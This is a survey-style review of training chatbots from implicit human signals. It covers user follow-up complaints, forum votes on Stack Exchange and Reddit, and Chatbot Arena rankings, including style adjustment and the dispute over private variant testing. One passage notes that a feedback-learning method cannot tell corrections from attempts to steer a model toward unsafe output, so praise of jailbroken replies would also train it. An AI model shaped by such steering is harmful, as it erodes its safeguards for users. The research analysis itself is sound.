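Suppose a chatbot draws a graph and the user writes, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" Liu and colleagues use this message as an example of feedback, because it implies that the first graph fell short. But the message expresses no clear attitude to the graph, so under Peng and colleagues' instructions it would probably count as neutral. The same is true of a message that rephrases a request without complaining.

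Rephrased requests and requests for clarification made up 61 of the 101 cases in the 2024 hand count. Removing the same proportion from Liu and colleagues' 88% would leave about 35%, so the definition could account for roughly three-quarters of the gap. This estimate is rough because the hand count comes from a different log and some rephrased requests contain a clear complaint.

The choice of conversations may explain some of the remaining difference. Liu and colleagues' WildChat sample was small, and 30 of its 34 conversations reached a third user turn, while Jin and colleagues put the average WildChat conversation at 2.54 turns. Feedback becomes more common as conversations go on. Jin and colleagues classed 83% of user messages after the fifth turn as new attempts with feedback.

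### Learning from dissatisfaction

By any of these counts, complaints far outnumber praise. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method designed around this imbalance. It uses WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat labelled by GPT-4. GPT-4 first derived criteria for satisfaction from conversations that users had rated with thumbs, then applied them to the rest. It labelled about 12% of conversations as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction.

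DRIFT trains a model by DPO. The rejected response in each pair is a real reply that disappointed a user, and the preferred one is a new answer that the model being trained generates when given the user's complaint. After each round, the improved model generates new answers for the next. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 in two rounds. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, the win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. The length-corrected win rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so much of the gain probably came from longer answers.

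It is also unclear how much the complaints contributed. Hiding them from the model while it wrote its new answers made little difference to its WildBench score, which was 51.0. Wang and colleagues also ran DRIFT on UltraFeedback, where the ratings come from GPT-4, not users. This raised the WildBench score of the larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 55.1 to 59.3, slightly above the 58.3 it reached with real complaints.

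Another possible explanation is the age of WildChat's replies, which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores only 30 on WildBench, so a new answer from Qwen2.5 would often be better than an old reply whether or not anyone had complained. This would also explain the results of SPIN, a rival method that treats replies that satisfied users as the preferred ones. Two rounds of SPIN lowered the smaller model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 37.9, perhaps by making the model more like the older chatbots. Using old replies that drew no complaint as the rejected responses would show whether dissatisfaction itself matters.

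Jin and colleagues at Meta also used DPO, but they had a model revise its earlier reply after reading the follow-up and treated the revision as preferred to the original. Without filtering, these pairs improved results by only 2.5 points on requests from WildChat users and 3.3 points on standard tests. Filtering them with reward models raised the gains to 23.4 and 17.7 points, so much of the benefit depended on reward models, which are usually trained on preference data. Conversations from 1,268 people gave better results than the same amount of data from ten, and Peng and colleagues likewise found that more users made a better reward model.

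Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a separate classifier or reward model. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they had asked for one word. The training program now calculates how likely the model was to write each word of its reply, first without the objection and then with the objection added to the prompt. The signal for each word is

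log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

If the objection lowers the probability of "water" from 0.50 to 0.05, the signal is log(0.05/0.50), or about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely in this position. Words that become more likely get a positive signal. When the follow-up is unrelated, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, the probabilities hardly change, so training changes the model very little.

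The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2 after training on WildFeedback conversations, and from 14.0% to 15.5% on a set of hard prompts, mostly mathematics and coding. Training on randomly chosen WildChat conversations raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only to 50.7% and lowered the hard-prompt score to 13.4%. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method doesn't distinguish a well-meant correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. Messages from the users who praised jailbroken replies would therefore also train the model.

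### Language models as judges of satisfaction

Language models did most of the judging in these experiments, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that such judges undervalue feedback. They had two models revise replies that real users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing it raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large Gemini model and from 26% to 53% for a small Qwen model. Yet an AI judge that saw only the request and the two revisions more often preferred the one written without the complaint. Even when only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose it just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

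This may explain some of Liu and colleagues' results. A reward model compared two sets of new answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to WildChat requests, one written after reading the user's complaint and the other from scratch. The answers written after reading the complaint won only 9% of the time when the reward model couldn't see the complaint. They won 44% of the time when it could, which was still no more often than they lost.

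The figures for real complaints are not very reliable, because a language model also decided whether each problem had been fixed, and it agreed poorly with a human check (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). So the team also planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. For these planted errors, the model's agreement with the human check was 0.81. When only the revision written with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one. Judges therefore seem to miss real corrections, particularly those that a strong model could not make unaided.

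Predicting satisfaction without a follow-up message is also difficult. *BoRP* (2026) proposes estimating it from a language model's internal activity instead of asking the model for a verdict, so that a company could score every conversation in an A/B test. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) compared AI judges' predictions with the satisfaction of people using a personalised research tool. The judges were unreliable, and adding up to six worked examples to their instructions did not help. The paper recommends training reward models on real users' satisfaction instead.

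## Forum votes as preference labels

A forum vote is already a number, so no language model has to infer what the user meant, as it would with a follow-up message. A popular question also attracts several answers to compare. But forum members can usually see how others have voted, which may influence their own votes.

### Turning votes into pairs

An early large-scale attempt to learn from forum votes came from Anthropic. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, took answers from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and gave each one a score:

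log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number

An answer's score increased by 1 if the asker had accepted it, and answers with a negative vote count scored −1. Each comparison paired two answers to the same question with different scores, and the higher-scoring one counted as better.

Because of the logarithm, the ratio between upvote counts matters more than the difference. Answers with one and three upvotes score 1 and 2, so they can form a pair, while answers with 100 and 150 upvotes can't because both score 7. An accepted answer with one upvote scores 2, the same as an unaccepted answer with three.

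This method produced 5.8 million training pairs. Another 1.1 million came from subreddits (themed Reddit forums) that the team thought were of good quality. In each Reddit pair, the comment with more upvotes counted as the preferred one. A further 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism.

The team used these pairs to prepare a model for learning from smaller datasets, a step it called preference model pre-training. The model then trained on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of the target task, such as choosing the better of two summaries. With 500 pairs from the target task, pre-training clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters but not smaller ones. With 5,000, it helped less. Most of the test tasks were about ethics or everyday plausibility, and only the summaries came with annotators' rankings of competing responses.

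Pre-training on forum votes worked better when the model learned to label answer A good and answer B bad than when it learned to rank A above B. This raised accuracy on the later tasks by about five percentage points with 500 pairs and two points with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model trained on one ranking has to unlearn parts of it when the next task ranks things differently. The model also had to keep training on ordinary text prediction, using the better answers. Models pre-trained on the votes alone usually ended up worse than models with no such pre-training, perhaps because they relied on superficial features such as length.

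### The later comment with the higher score

Early comments on Reddit tend to collect more votes because more people see them. Anthropic's Reddit pairs don't account for this. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits on subjects from cooking to legal advice, is meant to correct for it. SHP includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score (upvotes minus downvotes, plus 1). One line of its documentation reverses the order of the comments, but the rest is consistent with this rule.

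Suppose a post has three comments:

| Comment | Time of posting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 a.m. | 41 |
| B | 8 a.m. | 61 |
| C | 9 a.m. | 21 |

B was posted after A but has a higher score, so the dataset records that people preferred B to A. A and B both scored higher than C, but they also had more time to collect votes, so the dataset leaves out both pairs with C.

The rule assumes that the earlier comment, A, had at least as many readers as B. This would be true if everyone who opened the page read every comment, even if B appeared at a busier hour, because A would still be on the page. But few people read a long discussion to the end, so the number of readers a comment gets depends on where the site places it. Suppose 100 people read A overnight. In the morning B gets a few quick votes and the site moves it to the top, where 2,000 people read it. Only 300 of them scroll down to A.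 If 10% of A's 400 readers upvote it and 3% of B's 2,000 readers upvote B, the scores are 41 and 61. B scores higher, although A's readers were more than three times as likely to upvote A as B's readers were to upvote B.

The first comment on a post can also never win a pair, however good it is. Like the rule about skipped search results, this rule produces evidence only against the existing order. Any sign that a comment came late therefore predicts a win. For example, a comment that says the other answers are wrong must have come after them, so a reward model could learn to treat such criticism as a mark of quality.

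The choice of posts introduces further bias. Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts in a subreddit, so the Stanford team started with those and searched for similar ones. It excluded posts with a score below 10 and comments with a score below 2. The dataset therefore contains popular posts and mostly well-liked comments, with few really bad answers. The team had no agreement with Reddit and relied on its terms of use, which offered a revocable licence. All the posts date from before 2023, when chatbots were only starting to become popular. Anyone who scrapes newer posts will also have to consider which ones a chatbot wrote.

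A language model with 3 billion parameters, trained partly on SHP, correctly predicts which comment voters preferred in 72.8% of new pairs. This accuracy is useful only if votes reflect something worth predicting.

### How one vote leads to another

In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested whether people vote differently when they see a higher score. Their five-month experiment covered 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit. They picked some comments at random, so that these were no better or worse on average than the others, and gave each an artificial upvote or downvote.

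One artificial upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment. If 5% of readers would otherwise have upvoted it, 6.6% would do so after the artificial vote. The effect accumulated and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. The researchers attribute the herding partly to changed opinions and partly to more people voting, on a site where people already tended to upvote.

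MIT News reported that herding occurred in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not of economics, IT, general news or "fun". The IT result suggests that herding may be less of a problem on technical forums. But these were comments on news stories, and people may vote differently on answers to questions.

For preference labels, herding matters most when the scores are close. Suppose two equally good comments would each have finished with a score of 20, but one got a lucky early vote and finished with 25. If labels depend only on which score is higher, the lucky comment is labeled as preferred. If it was posted later, the pair also passes the timing test in SHP. A 25% boost could not reverse a pair with scores of 200 and 20. The Stanford team suggests training only on pairs in which one score is at least double the other, which would exclude a gap caused by an average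 herding effect, but not one caused by an early vote that raised a comment's score far more than average.

Herding also means that 60 upvotes contain less information than 60 separate judgements, and that the first few voters have an outsized influence. These early voters may be a small group. *GuessTheKarma* (2018) reports on a game that collected independent judgements of pairs of Reddit images. When asked about their habits, 63.4% of the players said they voted on posts, but only 12.9% said they voted on the page where new posts appear.

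### What people vote for

*The Language of Approval* (2025) treats a Reddit score as a sign of a community's approval, not a guarantee of accuracy or quality. People approve of comments for many reasons, including helpfulness. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared the qualities that predict votes in a subreddit for academics with those that language models favour. Voters gave high priority to whether a comment answered the question. When the models wrote answers meant to deserve higher scores, they mainly made them longer.

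People also upvote comments they agree with. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) gives an example from SHP in which someone asks whether anybody else reduces the sugar in recipes. The top comment, with a score of 101, explains how sugar balances the rich ingredients in a cheesecake. Another comment, with a score of 15, says little more than that its writer always halves the sugar. It offers almost no useful advice, but many readers probably do the same.

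Other comments score well because they are entertaining or intriguing. When someone asked why shower water feels different on the head and the body, a reply telling them to google "human homunculus" scored 21, while one explaining how wet hair slows heat transfer scored 9. SHP therefore counts the first as better. On a joke forum, though, being funny is the goal. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) groups votes on jokes, short stories and mathematical answers as "community votes", but these votes clearly reward different things.

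*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) notes that votes also depend on how people write and on the behaviour that each community rewards. The history subreddit in SHP expects citations, for example, while most of the others do not. More than a tenth of SHP comes from the changemyview subreddit, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A chatbot trained on those votes might argue with users who had only asked for help.

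A single label does not show which of these reasons applied. The Stanford team warns that the winning comment may not be the more factual one, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries.

### Using the size of the gap

Most training methods treat a win by one vote like a win by a hundred. VPO, or vote-based preference optimisation, uses the scores to decide how confident the model should be. If the two comments have scores *v*₁ and *v*₂, the target probability that people prefer the first is

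(v₁ + 1) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2)

The added numbers pull the estimate towards 50% when there are few votes. The table shows some results for comments in the sugar discussion. The last column gives the gap in Bradley-Terry scores that corresponds to each target.

| Scores | Ordinary target | VPO target | Score gap at the VPO target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 and 9 | 100% | 91% | 2.32 |
| 14 and 9 | 100% | 60% | 0.41 |
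| 15 and 14 | 100% | 52% | 0.06 |

Ordinary training keeps pushing the scores apart, even for the last pair, because no finite gap gives a probability of 100%. VPO stops pushing once the gap gives the target probability. This also limits the damage from herding, since the lucky comment that beat an equally good one by 25 to 20 would get a target of only 55%.

Cho and colleagues trained two small models on SHP, using both ordinary DPO, the training method described in the previous section, and VPO, which adds these targets to DPO. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to general instructions with those it gave before this training, with a correction for length. Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, had a win rate of 55.9% with ordinary DPO and 56.7% with VPO. LLaMA, with 7 billion, had a win rate of 24% with ordinary DPO and 50% with VPO. Ordinary DPO therefore made LLaMA much worse,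 while VPO left it about as good as before. The vote counts may explain only a small part of this difference, because a rival method that assumed the same amount of noise in every pair reached 45% on LLaMA.

The formula also treats every vote as an independent choice between the two comments, but people vote on one comment at a time and can see its score. The top answer to the shower question scored 6,018, which gives it a target of 99.6% against the homunculus reply. Many of its voters may never have scrolled down to that reply.

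Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models on Stack Exchange pairs grouped by the difference in votes and concluded that the models performed about equally well. At predicting votes on Chatbot Arena, a model trained on differences of one or two votes scored 63.1%, and one trained on differences of at least 11 scored 62.5%. On two other tests the models differed by four or five points, but in opposite directions. These results don't contradict the advice to look for large ratios, because most Stack Exchange answers have fewer than ten upvotes, so a difference of two votes may mean that one answer has three times as many as the other.

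### Comparing votes with people's judgements

The most direct test of votes as preference labels is to ask experts whether they prefer the answers with more votes. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields to compare pairs of answers from two subreddits. On average, they preferred the highly upvoted answer 62.4% of the time. Across a larger set that included AI-written answers, experts in the same field agreed with each other about 80% of the time.

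The figure for votes ranged from 40% in technology to 80% in history, but most fields had only ten pairs and history had five. With 65 pairs in total, the true average could be from about 50% to 75%. Votes probably contain some information about quality, but much less than an expert's opinion.

A further difficulty for reward models trained on votes is that they have to judge text written by AI. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, trained a small model, with 220 million parameters, on votes from Stack Exchange. On pairs of AI-written answers to difficult research questions, the model agreed with annotators only 38.3% of the time, which is worse than chance. When the pairs compared GPT-4 with the older ChatGPT, annotators preferred GPT-4 94% of the time, but the model agreed with them on just 28% of pairs.

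The team then added other kinds of training pairs, one at a time.

| Training pairs | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| Votes only | 38.3% |
| + relevant answers preferred to answers to a different question | 34.2% |
| + AI answers written with sources preferred to AI answers without them | 56.5% |
| + all the other kinds | 66.8% |

The other kinds included correct answers paired with versions containing planted errors. Rosset and colleagues attribute the poor result for votes to noise, differences in style between people and AI, and a lack of irrelevant answers on Stack Exchange. The table suggests that style was the problem, because adding irrelevant answers did not help, while agreement rose sharply once the training data included text written by AI. This change was less successful on another set of AI-written answers, from OpenAI's web-browsing model WebGPT, where agreement rose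 from 51.1% to 58.1%. Always choosing the longer answer would have achieved 56.7%.

Wang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, got better results from votes alone. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and compared its percentage of correct choices with that of ArmoRM, a conventional reward model.

| Training data | Chatbot Arena votes | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
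|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| ArmoRM | 60.2 | 89.8 | 75.4 |

The model trained on Stack Exchange predicted the Arena votes slightly better than ArmoRM did, but it did worse on the other two tests. Its results may differ from those of Rosset and colleagues partly because this model was about 30 times larger. It was also newer and had probably trained on far more AI-written text before it learned from any votes.

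The choice of forum matters. Stack Exchange votes may be more useful because the site is strictly moderated. The topic seems to matter less, since a model trained only on the mathematics forum predicted Arena votes just as well (62.9%). The model had presumably learned features of good explanations that apply across subjects.

### What more votes can add

Wang and colleagues then increased the training data to 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and the model to 72 billion parameters. With more data, the largest model got steadily better at spotting planted errors and at choosing correct answers in mathematics and coding. But its performance at predicting what people or AI judges preferred levelled off early and sometimes declined.

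The team's explanation is that people like long, heavily formatted answers, while the model learned to ignore length and formatting. Some evidence supports this. Early in training, the model chose correctly in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had more votes but only 57% of pairs where the shorter one did, and the lower figure rose as training continued. But style cannot fully explain the results, because correcting for length and formatting barely changed them on HelpSteer2, whose annotators followed detailed guidelines. More votes did not help there either. Perhaps forum voters and annotators have partly different preferences, and the model soon learns the ones they share.

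Training on votes was still useful before training on annotators' judgements, as it had been for Anthropic. The table shows the largest model's accuracy after training on annotated data, with and without earlier training on the 15 million votes.

| Later training data | Test | Without votes | With votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | Arena votes | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | Code | 60.8% | 69.3% |
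| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | Arena votes | 68.1% | 68.9% |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | Code | 72.2% | 73.5% |

The votes helped most when annotated data were scarce and the task had a correct answer. They did not consistently improve safety, probably because Stack Exchange users rarely vote on whether a dangerous request should be refused.

### Learning from writing that nobody rated

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, dispense with votes altogether. Their method, PUGC, starts with something a person has written, such as a book review, and turns it into a preference pair in four steps:

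1. A language model writes a question that the text might answer.
2. The same model checks that the text contains enough information to answer it, and discards the question if not.
3. The chatbot that the developer wants to improve writes several responses.
4. A reward model scores the responses, using the original text as a reference, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form the pair.

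The team applied this to 60,000 texts and trained a version of Mistral-7B by DPO. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.1% to 35.9%. Training on standard prompts from UltraFeedback, with the same reward model but no reference texts, raised it only to 26.6%. In a separate check on 202 pairs of responses, the reference texts raised the reward model's agreement with GPT-4 Turbo by about eight points on average. The number of texts mattered more than their quality. The method brought little improvement in mathematics, programming or summarising, which the team attributes partly to the reward model's weakness in reasoning.

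Tan and colleagues describe the texts as containing their writers' implicit preferences. This seems overstated, because the writers never compared two responses, and the sample included computer code and general web pages as well as forum posts. The reward model can use a text to identify what a well-informed answer might include, but it still chooses the better response itself. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the finished chatbots, so the results show that human writing can bring one AI judge's ratings closer to another's, but provide little evidence about which answers people would prefer.

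## Public head-to-head voting on models

Chatbot Arena shows a visitor two fresh answers side by side. This avoids two problems with forum votes, where members compare answers posted at different times and can usually see everyone else's votes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in 2023. It later became a company called LMArena and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, according to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explicado* (2026).

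### From a prompt to a ranking

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and votes on answers from two unnamed models, and then the site reveals the names. Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes cast before the names appear count. Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, but those votes don't affect the ranking.

Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes, which takes into account the strength of each model's opponents. Simply counting wins would penalise a model that happened to face strong ones. Arena reports the scores on a scale like chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%, ignoring ties. Under the current rules, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, and typically gets more.

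Arena excludes some votes when it calculates its ranking. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two filters that the company strengthened in July 2025. One limits how often the most common prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes. The other removes conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering, for example by asking its name (under 4% of votes). People can still try to push a model up the ranking by casting dishonest votes.

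### What Arena controls and what it leaves to visitors

Arena's biggest improvement on forum votes is that it chooses the models at random, so differences between visitors don't systematically favour one model. Both answers respond to the same prompt, and neither has had longer to collect votes. Visitors also can't see how others voted, so the herding found on forums can't occur.

Visitors decide almost everything else. Anyone can take part and vote as often as they like, so the ranking reflects the tastes of people who enjoy testing chatbots, weighted by how much they vote. Visitors also choose the prompts. When Arena sorted these prompts in November 2025, it classed about a third as hard and only 5.5% as expert-level. Visitors get no guidelines on what makes an answer better, and they don't have to check facts.

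In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies. Arena treats both as biases and adds a term for each to its calculation. The left-hand advantage is clearly a bias, but favouring the same company may partly be a real preference, since someone who chose to chat with a company's model probably likes how that company's models write.

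### Whether votes agree with experts

The best evidence in favour of the votes comes from the platform's founders. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues had two Berkeley graduate students judge answers that visitors had already voted on, using a search engine to check facts. The votes agreed with the students' choices 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the student and the models, while the students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. So visitors did almost as well as a second expert would have. But every comparison was between GPT-4 Turbo and a much weaker model, and such pairs are easier to judge than two leading models.

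Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and so competes with Arena, reached the opposite conclusion. Its staff reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters preferred an answer that invented a line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*.

By Surge AI's figure, the votes are no better than random choices, since two people choosing at random between two answers would disagree half the time. This figure is hard to reconcile with the founders' result, unless the 500 votes came mostly from battles between closely matched models or the reviewers valued very different things from the voters. The Dorothy example is more persuasive than the percentage because it shows a specific mistake that a hurried visitor would make.

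A ranking can be fairly reliable even if single votes are not. As with annotators, more votes average out careless mistakes but not shared tastes. By Messenger Bot's count, the text leaderboard held about 5.8 million votes on 339 models in April 2026. Each vote involves two models, so each model had about 34,000 votes on average, enough to reduce the chance error in a typical score to about two points.

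### Adjusting the scores for style

Length is the best-documented of the tastes that voters share. In August 2024, visitors wondered why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that then ran the site, found that much of the answer was style. The group added a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

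P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + γz))

Here *r* is each model's score, as before; *z* measures how much longer A's answer is than B's; and γ (gamma) is the advantage of extra length. The program estimates γ and all the scores together from the votes. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, γ accounts for that advantage, and a model no longer gets a higher score just for writing longer answers.

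To calculate *z*, the group divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The group then rescales these numbers so that it can compare length with formatting (headers, bold text and lists).

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If one unit of *z* is a standard deviation, as is usual, a model whose answer is longer by that amount would beat an equally good model about 56% of the time. When the group left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists.

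Adjusting for all four features changed the ranking considerably.

| Model | Rank on all prompts, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The adjustment for length can overcorrect. A maths answer that shows its working is longer than one that doesn't, and often better, but the formula treats useful length and padding the same way. LMSYS acknowledges this and hoped to run randomised trials, which could separate the two by varying length while keeping the content the same.

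The adjustment also covers only the features that someone has thought to measure. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues noted that newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive, and introduced a similar correction for sentiment. In August 2025, Arena found that style had a different effect for models that search the web, so it went back to unadjusted scores on the leaderboard for those models.

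### Llama 4 and private testing

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place. Users of the released model were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* explains that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". In an example from Surge AI, this version was asked about the time and buried its answer under bullet points, bold text and emojis.

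The operators published more than 2,000 of the Meta entry's battles and added the public version of the model to the site. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), they wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The votes may well have measured the customised model's popularity correctly, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about the public version.

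Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the launch, or 43 including those on the leaderboard for image understanding. Google had tested ten, and academic labs none. The researchers looked for models under code names in about 5,800 battles they collected from the site between January and March 2025. A company could see the scores of all its variants, release one and leave the others unpublished.

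Several members of the team work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. The team began investigating after noticing that one of those models appeared in few battles. They argue that private testing was an undisclosed privilege for a few companies.

Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large labs submit more because they develop more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. These points weaken the charge of favouritism, but some of Cohere's tests were part of the investigation itself, and an open policy helps only the companies that know about it.

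Arena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this disappointing because it didn't address the main problem. A company that tests many variants and releases the highest scorer follows that rule, but the published score will still tend to be too high.

### How much the best of many overstates

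Suppose a company tests several equally good variants and picks the one with the highest score. Each score has some error because a different set of people votes on each variant, so the winner was probably lucky. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high (a standard error is the typical size of a chance error), and the highest of 27 about 2.0.

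The standard error of an Arena score is about 11 points with 1,000 votes and about six with 3,000. The table gives the expected overstatement.

| Variants tested | In standard errors | Points, with 1,000 votes each | Points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 | 14 |

A 22-point advantage reflects a small difference in quality, since it means winning 53% of battles instead of 50%. But the models on the leaderboard have similar scores. When Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, it scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries.

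Arena objected that the margins of error for the two scores overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, as the scores of two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But the criticism still holds, because a company that publishes only the higher score is exploiting that noise.

The dispute over the size of the effect is easier to settle. Singh and colleagues reported in one passage that their simulations showed a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. These can't both describe the same simulation, since more variants should bring a larger gain. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh's team had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in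 the table. For equally good variants, Arena's figure is much more realistic than 100.

Real variants differ in quality, though. Suppose their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is 11. The best of ten would then score about 35 points above the average variant, with about 27 of those points due to a real difference and eight due to luck. Singh and colleagues found some sign of real differences when they submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. The two versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them.

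Arena argues that a benchmark should work this way because it helps companies find their best models, but that depends on what "best" means. The 27 points are real only in that Arena's visitors would keep preferring that variant. A company with 27 variants can pick the one that best suits visitors' taste for length or cheerfulness, and more votes would confirm the choice.

More votes reduce the part of a score that is due to luck. If a variant's score was 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 new votes would cut the overstatement to about seven points. Since September 2025, Arena has labelled the score of any model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. The label flags the inflated score but doesn't correct it. Counting only votes cast after release would correct it. Arena can evidently restrict votes by date, since in July 2026 it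 recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the scores of all private variants and to set a fixed limit, perhaps three, on how many each company could test at once. Arena's rules, as saved in October 2026, require neither. Companies can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. Willison suggested a footnote giving the number of variants and their scores, so that readers could adjust for the private testing themselves.

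### Who gets the data

A company whose models appear in more battles also learns more about what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. Another 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9%.

Developers can collect more prompts by testing more variants. When the team at Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Developers also collect more when the site shows their models more often. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. A company that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt sent to it, while developers who rely on another company to host theirs could request only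 20% of the data.

To test whether the data are useful, the team trained models on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena conversations, with the same total amount of training. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena conversations to 49.9% with 70%. Other tasks improved little, so the models seem to have learned what Arena's visitors ask and like rather than improved in general.

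Arena disputed the figures for open models, saying they account for 40.9% of the data, not 8.8%. The gap is mostly a difference in definition, since adding Singh and colleagues' two groups of open models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Its objection to the training experiment is stronger. ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts, and a language model judges the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that training on Arena data would double a model's win rate with human voters. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation comes from comparing existing models and may not hold for a model trained on prompts like those in the test.

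Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because visitors enjoy using them. It also gives less weight to battles between models that appear often, so that the extra battles don't distort the scores. This weighting protects the ranking, but a company whose models appear in more battles still collects more prompts.

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles on Arena, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. Removing models can affect scores as well as data. If an old model's opponents have since gone, few battles connect it with newer models, so the Bradley-Terry model has little evidence for ranking them against each other. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* committed it to a public list from June 2025.

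### Using the votes to build and test reward models

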